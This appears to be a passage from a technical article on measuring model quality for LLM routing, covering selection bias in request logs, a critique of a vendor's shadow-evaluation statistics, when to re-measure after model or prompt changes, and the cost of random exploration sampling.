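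On LLMRouterBench, CASE reduced the loss from trusting the log by 32%, from 0.0499 to 0.0338. Buying random results for 35% of the model-workload combinations cost about $2.39. Unlimited evidence would have reduced the loss only to 0.0318, because CASE makes one correction per model even if the log is more misleading on some workloads than on others. On RouterBench, the loss fell from 0.0784 to 0.0421. CASE didn't help when the log's requests had already been assigned at random, or when the budget was so small that it left little choice of models.

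Most of the benefit seems to come from the random re-runs, and little from choosing where to do them. On the video log, CASE lost 1.57 likes per thousand views, and spreading the same amount of evidence at random lost 1.59. Trusting the log lost 1.76, and neither method was clearly better than that. On LLMRouterBench, a different rule for choosing what to measure did about as well as CASE. An operator who finds the full procedure too complicated can probably get much of the gain by re-running random requests from every workload.

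Khosravi and Huo's comparison of the raw log with the true outcomes, at eight times the cheapest spend, also included a log corrected for selection bias:

| Basis of the allocation | Average quality | Spending per million requests |
|---|---:|---:|
| Raw log | 0.480 | $3,109 |
| Log corrected for selection bias | 0.492 | $3,850 |
| True outcomes | 0.526 | $4,386 |

Correcting the selection bias achieved only about a quarter of the possible gain in quality, and it also raised spending. The budget was $4,557 in every case, but the allocation based on the log left almost a third of it unspent because it assigned too much work to cheap models.

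Most of these tests replay benchmark data. They start with a complete table of scores, use a router to decide which scores the log will contain, and hide the rest. This makes it possible to calculate the loss exactly, but a real log may be misleading in other ways. The only production log in the tests contains videos instead of language models, so nobody has yet shown that CASE improves allocation in a live system.

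### A live check by a router's vendor

LiteLLM sells a tool that tests its router on a customer's live traffic. The tool sends copies of some requests through the router, while users still receive the current model's answer. An LLM judge then compares the two answers without labels showing which is which. Lo, a LiteLLM employee, reports in *Shadow Evaluations* that on the company's own traffic the router "matched or beat" the current model on 88.1% of 143 responses.

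LiteLLM's *Public Benchmarks* breaks this figure down. The router won 14 of the 143 comparisons (9.8%), tied 112 (78.3%) and lost 17 (11.9%). The 95% interval for the 88.1% it won or tied is about 82% to 92%, and should be somewhat wider if several responses came from the same conversation.

Most of the 88.1% are ties. Counted the same way, the current model matched or beat the router 90.2% of the time. A fairer summary is the router's wins minus its losses, which is −2.1 points, with an interval from −9.7 to 5.5. The two may be equally good, or the router may be worse by more than the 3-point tolerance in the running example.

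Lo treats each tie as equal quality at a lower price. But a judge may also declare a tie when both answers are bad or when it can't distinguish them. LiteLLM's Gemini test ran the judge on every pair in both orders and counted contradictory verdicts as ties. The verdict changed with the order on 32% of pairs. The live check makes only about one judge call per response, so it can't detect such contradictions.

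Lo doesn't name the judge used in this run, but the tool's default is Claude Sonnet 5. In the post's example configuration, the router can also pick Sonnet 5 to answer requests, so the model might judge its own answers. No person checked the verdicts in the reported result, and no customer saw the router's answers, so the check doesn't measure whether the router solved more problems.

LiteLLM has a clear interest in the result. In its post, it presents the 88.1% as settling the question of quality and asks why readers still pay for the most expensive models. The method is still worth copying, because it compares two answers to each real request and cost $1.55 in judge fees. LiteLLM has since added an option to grade each answer from 1 to 5 against the customer's own criteria. Its *Evaluate on Your Traffic* explains that a preference alone doesn't show whether either answer was good. Ramp's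 *Shadow models* describes a similar service, which copies a share of live requests to as many as three other models.

*LLMRouter* (2026) reports a test that used people's preferences instead of a judge. The researchers connected several routers to the messaging service Slack, trained them on 32 sessions and tested them on 8 others. The best router's choices matched users' preferences 77.1% of the time. Always choosing the smallest model matched them 55.1% of the time, and always choosing the largest matched them 41.5% of the time. Eight sessions are too few to establish how good the router is, but the result is a reason not to assume that users prefer the largest model.

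### When to measure again

Each new model version needs a new test, which the company can run on the stored requests. Public benchmarks help the company choose which new releases to test. If the judge changes, the company has to measure the judge's errors again using the existing human labels.

When prices change, the company can keep its quality measurements and solve the allocation problem again with the new prices. If Medium became cheaper than Small, for example, the tolerance rule would give Medium the summaries as well. When the workloads' shares of traffic change, the company again needs no new measurements, and it has to recalculate only under the budget rule. It needs a new test when the requests within a workload change, for instance because a new group of customers arrives or because prompts drift over time, as Seegmiller and Preum observed.

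Quality can also fall when the model stays the same. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces complaints from March and April 2026 to three changes to its coding agent. Anthropic had lowered the default amount of reasoning, introduced a bug that repeatedly deleted the model's earlier reasoning, and added an instruction to keep answers short. The instruction had passed several weeks of internal testing, but one test in a broader set that Anthropic ran later showed a 3% drop for two models.

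A drop of that size is hard to notice. By Wang's rule, an operator whose model succeeds 80% of the time needs about 1,400 requests for an 80% chance of detecting a 3-point drop. A weekly check of 100 requests would catch only much larger drops. Running a full test before changing a prompt or setting is therefore better than relying on monitoring afterwards.

The company also needs to keep sampling some requests at random, because its log becomes selective again as soon as the new allocation starts. If Small receives no support requests, the company can't tell from the log whether Small has improved at them.

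Suppose the company handles 100,000 requests a month and picks one of its three models at random for each of 2% of them. Those 2,000 requests would average a quality of 0.833 instead of 0.87, so about 74 fewer would succeed, and the bill would rise by less than $2. Most of the additional failures would be in coding, where Small does badly. The company could reduce them by picking Small less often for the random coding requests, while recording each model's probability of being picked.

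Re-running 2,000 requests on the two models that didn't serve them would harm no customers but cost about $20 in model fees. Comparing each new answer with the original would take 4,000 judge calls, which would cost another $43 at the rate LiteLLM paid, about 1.1 cents per comparison. The total is about a sixth of the company's $380 monthly bill, excluding human labels. With the 1,000 support requests in the sample, the company could compare two models to within about 2 points, while random assignment would let it compare Medium and Small only to within about 5.5.

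Some routers measure quality continuously. *OrcaRouter* (2026) describes one that starts from test results for every candidate model and updates its estimates from feedback after each request. Such a router gets feedback only on the model it chose, so it has to keep trying the others occasionally. If the feedback favours one model for the wrong reasons, the router will favour that model too, and more traffic will strengthen the bias.
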